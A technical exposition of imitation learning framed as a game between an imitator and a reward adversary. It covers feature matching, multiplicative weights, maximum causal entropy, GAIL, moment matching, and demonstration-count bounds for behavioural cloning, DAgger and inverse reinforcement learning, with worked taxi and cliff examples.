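Imitation can be treated as a two-player game. The imitator chooses a policy, and an adversary chooses, from a class of possible rewards, the one under which that policy compares worst with the expert. If the policy falls short of the expert by at most 0.1 under every reward in the class, it also falls short by at most 0.1 under the true reward, provided the class contains the true reward.

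The guarantee requires no model of how the expert chooses actions. The expert may procrastinate or misjudge probabilities, because the game compares the imitator only with what the expert achieved. The imitator still needs a reward class and some way to predict the results of its own policy, and it must observe everything the expert acts on.

Whether the imitator can be sure of beating the expert depends on the class of rewards. If the class contains the opposite of every reward in it, a policy that beats the expert under one reward does worse than the expert by the same amount under the opposite reward. An imitator that can't tell which of the two is the true reward can therefore guarantee matching the expert, but not beating it.

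### A game with two routes

Suppose a taxi ride gets one score for speed and one for comfort, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. The expert driver averages 0.6 for speed and 0.3 for comfort. The imitator can take the motorway, which averages 0.8 and 0.1, or the back roads, which average 0.5 and 0.5. It can also mix them by choosing a route at random before each ride.

If the observer knows that speed and comfort are both good, the weights are non-negative and we can scale them to sum to one. The imitator's best strategy is to take the motorway with probability 3/7 and the back roads with probability 4/7. It then averages 0.629 for speed and 0.329 for comfort, each 1/35 above the expert's average, so it beats the expert by 1/35 under every allowed weighting. Taking the motorway more often would reduce the lead on comfort, and taking it less often would reduce the lead on speed.

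The adversary's best weights are 4/7 for speed and 3/7 for comfort. Both routes then earn 0.5, while the expert earns 0.471. Under any other weights, the imitator could increase its lead by favouring one route.

Now suppose the observer doesn't know whether speed and comfort are good or bad. The weights may be negative, and their absolute values sum to at most one. Exceeding the expert's score on either feature is then as risky as falling short. The same mixture is still best because it minimizes the larger of the two differences from the expert's scores, but it guarantees only that the shortfall is at most 1/35. The adversary's best weights are now −4/7 and −3/7.

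| Weight on speed | Weight on comfort | Expert | Motorway | Back roads | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.629 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.329 |
| 4/7 | 3/7 | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −4/7 | −3/7 | −0.471 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

The demonstrations and the imitator's policy are the same in both games, but the "learned reward" reverses. An observer who took the adversary's weights for the driver's goals would conclude from the game that forbids negative weights that the driver values speed and comfort, and from the game that allows them that the driver avoids both. The adversary chooses the weights under which the imitator does worst compared with the expert, and these needn't resemble anything the expert wants.

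Planning with these weights doesn't recover the mixture either, because both routes earn the same reward under them. A planner might always take the motorway, which is 0.2 worse than the expert on comfort.

The imitator can fall short by 1/35 only because no mixture of the two routes matches the expert's scores exactly. If the imitator could also copy the expert, it could guarantee a gap of zero. The adversary would then have a range of equally good weights, including zero for both features.

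### When the order of play matters

In the formula above, the adversary chooses the reward after seeing the policy. Most algorithms instead fix a reward, compute the best policy for it and then change the reward, so they rely on the game having the same value whichever is chosen first, the policy or the reward.

The order of choice does matter if the taxi imitator can't mix routes. In the game with non-negative weights, an imitator that chooses first does better with the back roads. The adversary then puts all the weight on speed, where the imitator is 0.1 behind the expert. If the adversary chooses first, its best weights are 4/7 and 3/7, and either route beats the expert by 1/35. Mixing removes this difference because the imitator no longer commits to a single route.

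The two orders give the same value if the imitator's set of options and the reward class are both convex, the imitator's set is also closed and bounded, and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. A set is convex if any mixture of two members is also a member. The expected return is linear in the occupancy measure and in the reward, so the payoff meets the linearity condition. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set because flipping a coin once at the start to choose between two policies, then following the chosen one throughout, averages their occupancy measures. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities generally does not have this effect.

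The imitator can also turn such a mixture into a single policy. If $d$ is the mixture's occupancy measure, the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}d(s,a')}$$

has exactly the same one, and no other policy does, apart from differences in states the mixture never visits.

Arbital's online essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the two possible outcomes of Abbeel and Ng's version of the game. Either a single linear classifier can distinguish the expert from everything the imitator can do, or the imitator has a mixture of strategies that no linear classifier can distinguish from the expert. With neural networks, the conditions for exchanging the order of the players' moves usually fail, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. Algorithms that use neural networks may not reach an equilibrium.

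### Matching expected features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $r(s)=\sum_i w_if_i(s)$, with each feature between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights summing to at most one. A policy's expected features are the discounted totals

$$\mu_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t f_i(s_t)\Big],$$

so its expected return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

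$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi^E)-w\cdot\mu(\pi)|\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi^E)-\mu(\pi)\|_2 .$$

Because $w$ has length at most one, an imitator whose expected features are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's also has a return within $\epsilon$ of the expert's under every reward in the class.

The simpler of their two algorithms starts with any policy and repeats these steps:

1. Draw an arrow from the imitator's current expected features to the expert's and use it as the reward weights. This reward favours whatever the expert accumulates more of.
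2. Compute the best policy for that reward.
3. Mix the new policy into the current mixture in the proportion that brings its expected features closest to the expert's.

In the taxi game, starting from the motorway, the arrow points towards less speed and more comfort, so the algorithm adds the back roads. The closest mixture of the two routes uses the motorway 44% of the time and is 0.04 from the expert. Both components of the next arrow are negative, and the two routes are equally good under those weights, so the algorithm can't get any closer. In a real environment the algorithm can compute the best of all policies, and Abbeel and Ng prove that the distance then shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round until it is below $\epsilon$. The number of rounds grows at most like $k\log k$, where $k$ is the number of features.

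Matching also reproduces the expert's faults. Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator with five styles, each demonstrated for two minutes. One style was to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm learned to do that. They had no true reward to measure success, so they compared features and judged the driving by eye. They note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights the algorithm finds, although these generally made intuitive sense.

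### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use the fact that an observer often knows whether a feature is good or bad. They define every feature so that more of it is better and require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, as in the version of the taxi game where the imitator beats the expert.

Let $v$ be the largest lead over the expert that the imitator can guarantee. If the imitator can use every policy in the environment, $v$ can't be negative. Suppose the adversary chooses its weights first. The imitator can then respond with a policy that is optimal for those weights, which the expert can't beat. Since the order of play doesn't affect the value of the game, the imitator can also guarantee at least a tie when it moves first.

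Their algorithm keeps a positive number $W_i$ for each feature, starting at 1, and repeats four steps for $T$ rounds:

1. Divide each $W_i$ by the sum of them all to get weights $w_i$.
2. Compute the best policy for the reward $\sum_iw_if_i$.
3. Compute that policy's lead over the expert on each feature, $g_i=\mu_i(\pi)-\mu_i(\pi^E)$. A negative lead means that it is behind.
4. Multiply each $W_i$ by a factor that decreases exponentially with $g_i$, so that weight moves to the features on which the policy is behind.

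At the end, the imitator picks one of the $T$ policies at random, each with equal probability, and follows it throughout.

In the taxi game, the weights on speed and comfort start at one half each, which makes the back roads the better route. The back roads are 0.1 behind the expert on speed and 0.2 ahead on comfort, so the weight on speed rises. Once it passes 4/7, the motorway becomes the better route and the weight on speed starts to fall. Each round on the motorway lowers the logarithm of the ratio of the speed weight to the comfort weight by 4/3 as much as a round on the back roads raises it. So the weights can stay near 4/7 and 3/7 only if the motorway gets about three rounds in seven, which is the equilibrium mixture.

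The proof that this works in general combines two inequalities. Let $w^t$ be the weights and $g^t$ the leads in round $t$. Each policy is the best response to that round's weights, so its weighted lead is at least $v$:

$$w^t\cdot g^t\ge v.$$

The other inequality concerns regret, which is how much worse the adversary does by changing weights as it goes than it would have done by putting all the weight on the single best feature from the start. For multiplicative weights, the average regret $\rho_T$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log k/T}\,/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the policies do. Therefore

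$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}w^t\cdot g^t\;\le\;\min_i\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}g^t_i+\rho_T .$$

The left side is at least $v$, so the final mixture's lead is at least $v-\rho_T$ on its worst feature. Any allowed weighting averages the leads on the features, so the same bound holds under every reward in the class. To bring the regret below $\epsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of $\log k/(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ rounds. This number triples when the number of features $k$ grows from 10 to 1,000, while $k\log k$, the growth rate in Abbeel and Ng's bound, increases 300-fold.

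Syed and Schapire compared the methods in a three-lane driving simulator. The table shows the results of learning from a fast driver who was indifferent to collisions, from a bad driver who tried to hit cars and leave the road, and from no driver.

| Demonstrations | Method | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver (1.1 collisions per second) | Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
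| | Multiplicative weights | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad driver (2.23 collisions per second) | Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Multiplicative weights | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm achieved the same figures with no demonstrations, so its improvement on the bad driver comes from the assumption that collisions are bad. If the bad driver's goal was to hit cars, the true reward lay outside the class and the imitator failed badly by that driver's standard. Syed and Schapire advise including both a feature and its negative when the feature's sign is uncertain. The guaranteed lead $v$ is then zero, and the algorithm imitates the expert as feature matching does.

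A small error in the reward class has a limited effect on the gap between the expert's return and the imitator's. If the true reward is within $\epsilon_R$ of some reward in the class at every state, replacing one with the other changes each policy's return by at most $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, so the gap grows by at most $2\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_R=0.01$, the gap grows by at most 2, while the largest possible gap is 200 for rewards between −1 and 1.

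### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can have the same expected features, so feature matching alone doesn't determine which one to use. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, choose the one with the largest causal entropy. This is the total entropy of the policy's action choices, each conditioned only on what has happened so far. Also conditioning on later states would let the future influence earlier actions.

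Writing $\mathcal H(\pi)$ for the causal entropy, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathcal H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mu(\pi)=\mu(\pi^E).$$

To solve it, we give each feature a multiplier $\theta_i$ that charges the imitator for any mismatch. When the order of play can be exchanged, this gives the dual problem

$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\max_\pi\big[\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)+\mathcal H(\pi)\big]-\theta\cdot\mu(\pi^E)\Big\}.$$

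The inner maximum is the problem a soft-optimal expert solves when the reward is $\sum_i\theta_if_i$ and the entropy weight is 1. The soft Bellman equation from earlier gives its solution. This derivation doesn't require the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal, because entropy is used only to choose among policies with the same features. The observer still needs that assumption to interpret $\theta$ as the expert's own reward.

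The multipliers are easy to adjust because the derivative of the dual objective with respect to $\theta_i$ is $\mu_i(\pi_\theta)-\mu_i(\pi^E)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the soft-optimal policy for the current multipliers. $\theta_i$ rises when the expert collects more of feature $i$ than the imitator and falls when it collects less. At the solution the features match, so the imitation gap is zero for every reward that is a weighted sum of them. Entropy also solves the taxi-route problem, since the best response to a given reward is now a single policy.

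The method works only if some policy can match the expert's features. In the taxi game with only the two routes, no mixture of them can, so the multipliers would keep getting more negative and never converge. A finite log can cause the same problem, because the features measured in it may not be exactly achievable by any policy. The usual remedy is to allow a small mismatch, which amounts to penalising large multipliers.

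Ziebart and colleagues also give a reason to prefer maximum entropy for prediction: of all the ways to predict the expert's actions, it has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss over the behaviours that share the observed features. They tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five demonstrations made by adding noise to a good hovering controller. A competing method, based on finding a cost under which the demonstrations were optimal, produced a poor controller because no cost made the noisy demonstrations optimal. The controller that was optimal for the maximum-entropy cost outperformed the demonstrations under the original cost.

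*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relates the entropy-regularised version of this game to maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the expert's actions most likely. With unlimited data, the two methods select the same rewards. With a finite log, they still agree if transitions are deterministic, but if transitions are random, chance variation in the observed next states makes them differ. The game remains convex for rewards linear in the features, whereas the likelihood problem generally isn't.

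### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Features are hard to choose, and a poor list leaves out the true reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the adversary use any function of the state and action but charge it a penalty $\psi(r)$ for its choice:

$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{\max_r\big[J_r(\pi^E)-J_r(\pi)-\psi(r)\big]-\lambda\,\mathcal H(\pi)\Big\}.$$

For a given penalty, the inner maximum depends only on the difference between the imitator's and the expert's occupancy measures, so it acts as a distance between them. The choice of penalty determines which distance. Restricting the reward to a class is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the class and infinite outside it.

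| What the adversary may choose | What the imitator minimises, apart from entropy |
|---|---|
| Any reward, without penalty | Infinite unless the occupancy measures match exactly |
| Any reward between −1 and 1 | Sum of the absolute differences between occupancy measures, divided by $1-\gamma$ |
| Feature weights with squares summing to at most 1 | Euclidean distance between expected features |
| Feature weights with absolute values summing to at most 1 | Largest difference on any feature |
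| Non-negative feature weights summing to 1 | Largest shortfall on any feature |
| Ho and Ermon's penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures, up to a constant |

Ho and Ermon prove that inferring a reward with penalty $\psi$ and then computing its soft-optimal policy gives the same policy as minimising this distance directly. This result requires swapping the order of the minimum and maximum. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation with several agents, states the swap for an unrestricted reward class. Ho and Ermon's proof needs only a convex penalty, so it also covers restricted reward classes that are convex.

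The top row of the table is impractical with a finite log. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never appear in the demonstrations, so an exact match to the log would forbid the imitator from ever visiting them. Ho and Ermon's own penalty is more forgiving. It allows only positive rewards and charges the expected discounted total of $r-\log(1-e^{-r})$ along the expert's trajectories. If we write $D=e^{-r}$ and $d^E$ for the expert's occupancy measure, the adversary's problem becomes

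$$\max_D\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\Big[d^E(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)+d^\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)\Big].$$

This is the objective for training a classifier to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the imitator. The best classifier is $D=d^\pi/(d^\pi+d^E)$. As in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, training alternates between the classifier and the policy. The policy's reward here is $-\log D$, which is high for pairs that look like the expert's.

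Without the entropy bonus, a perfect match makes $D$ equal to 1/2 for every pair that the expert visits. The reward for those pairs is then $\log 2$ whatever the expert wanted, so a successful run doesn't recover even the log-policy reward, and its final reward contains no information about the expert's preferences.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only if the occupancy measures are the same, but a small value still allows a sizable gap. For rewards between −1 and 1, Pinsker's inequality bounds the gap by $2\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the divergence in its standard form, which is at most $\log 2$. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about 28, and the largest possible gap is 200.

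In their 2016 experiments, Ho and Ermon used nine simulated control tasks whose true reward they knew, with demonstrations of about 50 steps each. On the harder tasks, their adversarial method almost always achieved at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where random actions score zero. It matched the expert on a simulated humanoid, where behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. Behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method on a target-reaching task. Feature matching did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot, perhaps because its features couldn't describe the task. The adversarial method needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

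### Matching rewards or action values

Behavioural cloning doesn't need a simulator. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) treats it as another version of the game to explain what it loses by not using one. In the paper, a "moment" is the expected value of a function the adversary might choose. The setting has a fixed horizon of $T$ steps, no discounting, and rewards between −1 and 1.

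The adversary can compare total rewards along the expert's trajectories with total rewards along the imitator's. It can also compare action values, because the same imitation gap equals either of these sums:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi^E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[Q^{\pi}_t(s_t,a_t)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,Q^{\pi}_t(s_t,a)\Big],$$

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\sum_a\pi^E(a\mid s_t)\,Q^{\pi^E}_t(s_t,a)-Q^{\pi^E}_t(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

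The upper sum measures how much the imitator loses by choosing its own action in the states the expert visits. The imitator doesn't know its true action values, so the adversary may use any function that could represent them. The lower sum measures how much better the expert's action would have been in the states the imitator visits, so the expert has to be asked what it would do in those states.

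Suppose we scale the adversary's functions to a common size, and the imitator solves one of these games with an average error of $\epsilon$ per step. Swamy and colleagues prove the following upper bounds on the gap, up to constant factors.

| What the imitator matches | What it needs besides demonstrations | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | A simulator or the real environment | $\epsilon T$ |
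| Action values in the expert's states | Nothing | $\epsilon T^2$ |
| Action values in its own states | A simulator or the real environment, and an expert who answers queries | $\epsilon HT$ |

They also give examples in which the gap does grow as $\epsilon T$ when matching rewards and as $\epsilon T^2$ when matching action values in the expert's states. Suppose a path runs along a cliff, and a wrong first step leaves the imitator at the bottom for the remaining steps, losing 1 unit of reward at each. The expert never falls. Let $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$. If the adversary compares rewards along the imitator's own trajectories, the comparison includes the loss from every step at the bottom. An average error of 0.001 per step then means that the imitator falls with probability about 0.001 and loses about 0.1 on average.

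If the adversary sees only the expert's states, the error it measures includes the wrong first step but none of the time spent at the bottom. Because that one mistake is averaged over 100 steps, the same error of 0.001 can correspond to a 0.1 probability of falling, which makes the average loss about 10.

The constant $H$ in the bottom row of the table measures how much a single mistake lowers the total reward if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly, $H$ is small and querying the expert works about as well as matching rewards. On the cliff, even the expert can't climb back up, so $H$ is about $T$ and the bound is again of order $\epsilon T^2$.

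Matching rewards doesn't make the cliff safe, either. If the imitator takes a wrong step with probability 0.001 at each point on the path, it loses about 5 over 100 steps and about four times as much over 200. The bound of $\epsilon T$ still holds, because $\epsilon$ grows with the horizon when mistakes are permanent. To keep $\epsilon$ fixed, the imitator has to make mistakes less often as the path gets longer.

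These are worst cases, and imitators can do better on ordinary benchmarks. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, behavioural cloning matched the expert's performance when it had enough data. On one of them, a running robot, their reward-matching method needed far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning. In a toy drone task, the choice of functions also mattered. The expert avoided trees by swerving left or right, and an imitator that matched the average action flew straight into them, even with the expert correcting it. When the functions measured only whether the drone swerved, the imitator got through the forest.

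Reward matching can also take a lot of computation. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the imitator has to search over whole sequences, because each action affects everything after it. With four actions and 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences. An imitator that matches action values in the expert's states only has to choose among four actions at each of 20 known states.

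## How many demonstrations guarantee a match

The bounds for matching rewards and action values take the imitator's error per step as given. An observer with $n$ demonstrations also needs to know how small that error will be. Below, the expert makes $T$ decisions without discounting, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, and the imitator sees everything the expert acts on.

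### Compounding error

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with a deterministic expert at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon_t$, measured in the states the expert visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average over steps. Until its first disagreement, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it meets the same states equally often. Its first disagreement therefore comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$. After that it may be anywhere, and it can lose 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps from there on. Adding up gives

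$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T^2\epsilon.$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Researchers call the underlying problem compounding error. Supervised learning assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution, but an imitator's own actions determine which states it reaches.

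Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed training the imitator on the states it reaches itself. Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), starts by cloning the demonstrations. It then runs the cloned policy, asks the expert what to do in each state that policy reached, adds the answers to the data and fits a new policy to the full dataset. After many rounds, it returns the policy that does best in validation.

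To bound the gap, suppose the imitator acts for the first few steps and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later gives the imitator one more action. If that action is a mistake and the expert then takes over, the gap grows by at most $u$, which the previous section called $H$. Moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end takes $T$ such moves, so the gap is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the imitator's own states.

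Suppose a driver who drifts towards the kerb loses at most 3 units of reward before getting back on course, so $u = 3$. An error rate of 0.001 then loses at most 0.3 units over 100 steps, whereas the quadratic bound allows a loss of 10. On the cliff path, $u$ is about $T$, so the two bounds are about the same.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after on the order of $uT$ rounds (up to logarithmic factors), at least one of the policies has a gap of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. It isn't necessarily small, because early policies may reach states where no policy in the class can copy the expert.

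### From error rates to demonstrations

Ross and Bagnell's worst case shows how far an imitator with a given error rate can fall short of the expert, but an imitator with good data may never have that error rate. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that behavioural cloning solves the same example perfectly after one demonstration. They asked how the gap between expert and imitator depends on the number of demonstrations, $n$, for the best possible algorithm.

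They assume a finite set of states and allow the expert's rule to change from step to step. An imitator facing a deterministic expert can copy it wherever a demonstration has passed, so it errs only in states that no demonstration reached at that step. If the expert is in a given state at step $t$ with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ demonstrations miss the state and the expert then visits it is $p(1-p)^n$, which is at most $1/(en)$. Summing over states gives an error rate of at most $|S|/(en)$, and the quadratic bound turns this into a gap of order

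$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{n}.$$

In the worst case, no algorithm improves on this bound by more than a constant factor, even if it can query the expert throughout $n$ episodes. The proof uses an environment where an imitator in an unfamiliar state has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, and can't recover from a wrong guess. If the expert randomises, copying the observed action frequencies gives the same bound times $\log n$.

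Knowing the transition law helps because the imitator can work out where its actions lead in unfamiliar states. Rajaraman and colleagues use this in MIMIC-MD, an algorithm that copies a deterministic expert in states the demonstrations cover and elsewhere chooses actions that bring its distribution of visits close to an estimate of the expert's. Its gap is at most on the order of $\min\{T\sqrt{|S|/n},\ |S|T^{3/2}/n\}$. They also prove that no algorithm that knows the transition law can guarantee a gap below the order of $|S|T/n$.

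With 100 states, 50 steps and a target gap of 1, and ignoring constants, cloning needs 250,000 demonstrations and MIMIC-MD about 35,000. The lower bound when transitions are known is 5,000 demonstrations. For experts who randomise, Rajaraman and colleagues found no way to improve on cloning's bound by using the transition law.

### One rule for every step

If the expert's rule can change at every step, the imitator can't infer the expert's action in a state at step 4 from its action in the same state at step 3. With 100 states and 50 steps, the imitator has 5,000 separate actions to learn. In practice, one neural network usually chooses the action at every step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that using one network for every step changes how the number of demonstrations grows with $T$.

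The simplest case needs only a counting argument. Let $\Pi$ be a finite class of deterministic policies that contains the expert's. For any policy in it, let $\rho$ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. Since the two follow the same path up to the first disagreement, $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is acting. The policy agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\rho)^n\le e^{-\rho n}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, every policy that fits the whole log has $\rho\le\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and $R$, an episode with a disagreement loses at most $R$, so

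$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{R\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. With a million policies and $\delta=0.05$, about 170 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most $0.1R$, whether an episode has ten steps or ten thousand.

The older analysis bounded the average error per step by about $\log|\Pi|/n$, then multiplied by $T$ because the imitator can err at any of $T$ steps. Foster and colleagues note that both parts of this argument are tight on their own, but their worst cases don't coincide. Mistakes do the most damage when they are spread thinly over many episodes, which is also when they can be detected from the fewest demonstrations.

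Most policy classes also contain policies that randomise, and these need not fit the log perfectly. Foster and colleagues therefore use the logarithmic loss, which charges a policy $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for each of the expert's actions. Minimising the total charge is the same as maximising the likelihood of whole trajectories, because the transition probabilities don't depend on the policy. Standard theory then bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the imitator's distributions over trajectories $\tau$:

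$$\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P^{E}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P^{\hat\pi}(\tau)}\Big)^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the expert is deterministic, $\rho$ is at most four times this distance. The gap is then at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, which raises the number of demonstrations required from 170 to about 1,400.

This bound rests on two assumptions that the quadratic one doesn't. The first, that total reward is at most $R$, is partly a change of units, because $R$ equals $T$ when every step can earn up to 1. The difference comes mainly from the second, that $\log|\Pi|$ stays the same as $T$ grows, as it does when one rule covers every step. With a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to $T$, and the bound is again of order $T^2/n$, so Foster and colleagues don't contradict Rajaraman and colleagues. The argument also requires $\Pi$ to contain the expert's policy.

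In the 2024 experiments, longer episodes didn't widen the gap between imitator and expert for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, once rewards were on a common scale. The gap did widen on a task of closing brackets in the right order. The experts for longer bracket sequences also scored higher on a measure of network complexity, which suggests that the policy class had to grow with sequence length.

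Querying the expert doesn't improve the worst case here either. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every algorithm has an expected gap of at least order $T/n$, even though a single mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1. Queries do help in some problems. They help DAgger when each step has its own rule and mistakes are easy to repair. In another example, an imitator can match the expert exactly after only a few episodes by deliberately going to a state the expert never visits, where a query reveals which expert it is.

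An expert who randomises is harder to match. The bound becomes, up to constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{R\,\log n\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ adds up the variance in return that comes from the expert's own random choices at each step. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds $R^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that the term in $\sigma/\sqrt n$ is unavoidable. If each step can earn up to 1, $\sigma$ can be of order $T$, so a fixed accuracy can take on the order of $T^2$ demonstrations even with two candidate policies. Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for such experts shrinks faster, as $\log n/n$, but it concerns the gap averaged over possible logs. In that average, logs that lead the imitator to beat the expert offset logs that lead it to fall short.

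### Counting demonstrations for inverse reinforcement learning

An observer who knows the transition law can fit a reward instead of cloning, and might expect to need fewer demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate how many are needed in the entropy-regularised imitation game when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Earlier error bounds for such methods shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations.

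Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\phi(\tau)$ for the feature totals along a trajectory, and $J^*(\theta)$ for the highest possible return including the entropy bonus. The game chooses the $\theta$ that minimises the average of $J^*(\theta)-\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)$ over the demonstrations. Maximum likelihood instead minimises the average of $-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the soft-optimal policy for $\theta$. As mentioned in the previous section, the two agree with unlimited data but can differ on a finite log when transitions are random. To see why, take the soft-optimal policy formula, $\lambda\log\pi_\theta=Q-V$, and add it up along a trajectory:

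$$-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)=J^*(\theta)-\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V_t(s_t)-\mathbb E\big[V_t(s_t)\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big]\Big).$$

For $t=1$, the expectation is over starting states. The last sum is luck, meaning how much better the states turned out than the expert could have expected. Luck averages to zero over the population, and it is zero on every trajectory if the starting state is fixed and the transitions are deterministic. Otherwise, the average luck in a finite log can be positive.

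For example, suppose the expert chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a gamble that wins a prize half the time. The only unknown is the prize's value $\theta$, and $\lambda=1$. In 100 demonstrations the expert gambles 60 times and wins 36 times. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, so $\theta/2=\log(60/40)$, which gives $\theta=0.81$. The game matches the average number of prizes, 0.36, which would require gambling 72% of the time, so $\theta=1.89$. The expert was lucky to win 36 times instead of the expected 30, but an observer who uses the game would attribute the extra wins to a stronger preference for the prize.

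Behavioural cloning fits into the same framework. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that maximum likelihood over a policy class is equivalent to the game over the rewards $\lambda\log\pi$, one for each policy $\pi$ in the class. This holds even for a finite set of demonstrations with random transitions, because every state has value zero under such a reward, so the state a transition happens to lead to makes no difference to the value.

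### The Hessian and the rate

The Hessian $H(\theta)$ of $J^*$, its matrix of second derivatives, determines which weights an observer can learn. The first derivatives of $J^*$ are the expected feature totals of the soft-optimal policy, so the Hessian measures how quickly those totals change with the weights. Its kernel is the set of directions in which changing the weights doesn't change the totals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that $\theta$ and $\theta'$ produce the same distribution over trajectories if and only if $\theta-\theta'$ lies in the kernel of $H(\theta)$, and that the kernel is the same at every $\theta$. An observer can therefore test identifiability at any convenient weights, such as zero.

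With a fixed start and deterministic transitions, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the feature totals under the soft-optimal policy, divided by $\lambda$. A direction is in the kernel exactly when the corresponding combination of features has the same total on every possible trajectory. For example, a feature that counts steps in an episode of fixed length $T$ always totals $T$, so its direction is in the kernel.

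Suppose the kernel contains only zero. Let $\theta_*$ be the best weights in the class, $\pi_*$ their soft-optimal policy, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals. With enough demonstrations, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate $\hat\theta$ and its policy $\hat\pi$ satisfy, up to constant factors and a term in $1/n^2$,

$$(\hat\theta-\theta_*)^\top H(\theta_*)(\hat\theta-\theta_*)\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

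$$\mathrm{KL}(P^E,P^{\hat\pi})\;\lesssim\;\mathrm{KL}(P^E,P^{\pi_*})+\frac{d_*\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n},\qquad d_*=\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma\,H(\theta_*)^{-1}\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log ratio of the two trajectory probabilities. The number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it grows when changing the parameters in some direction barely affects behaviour.

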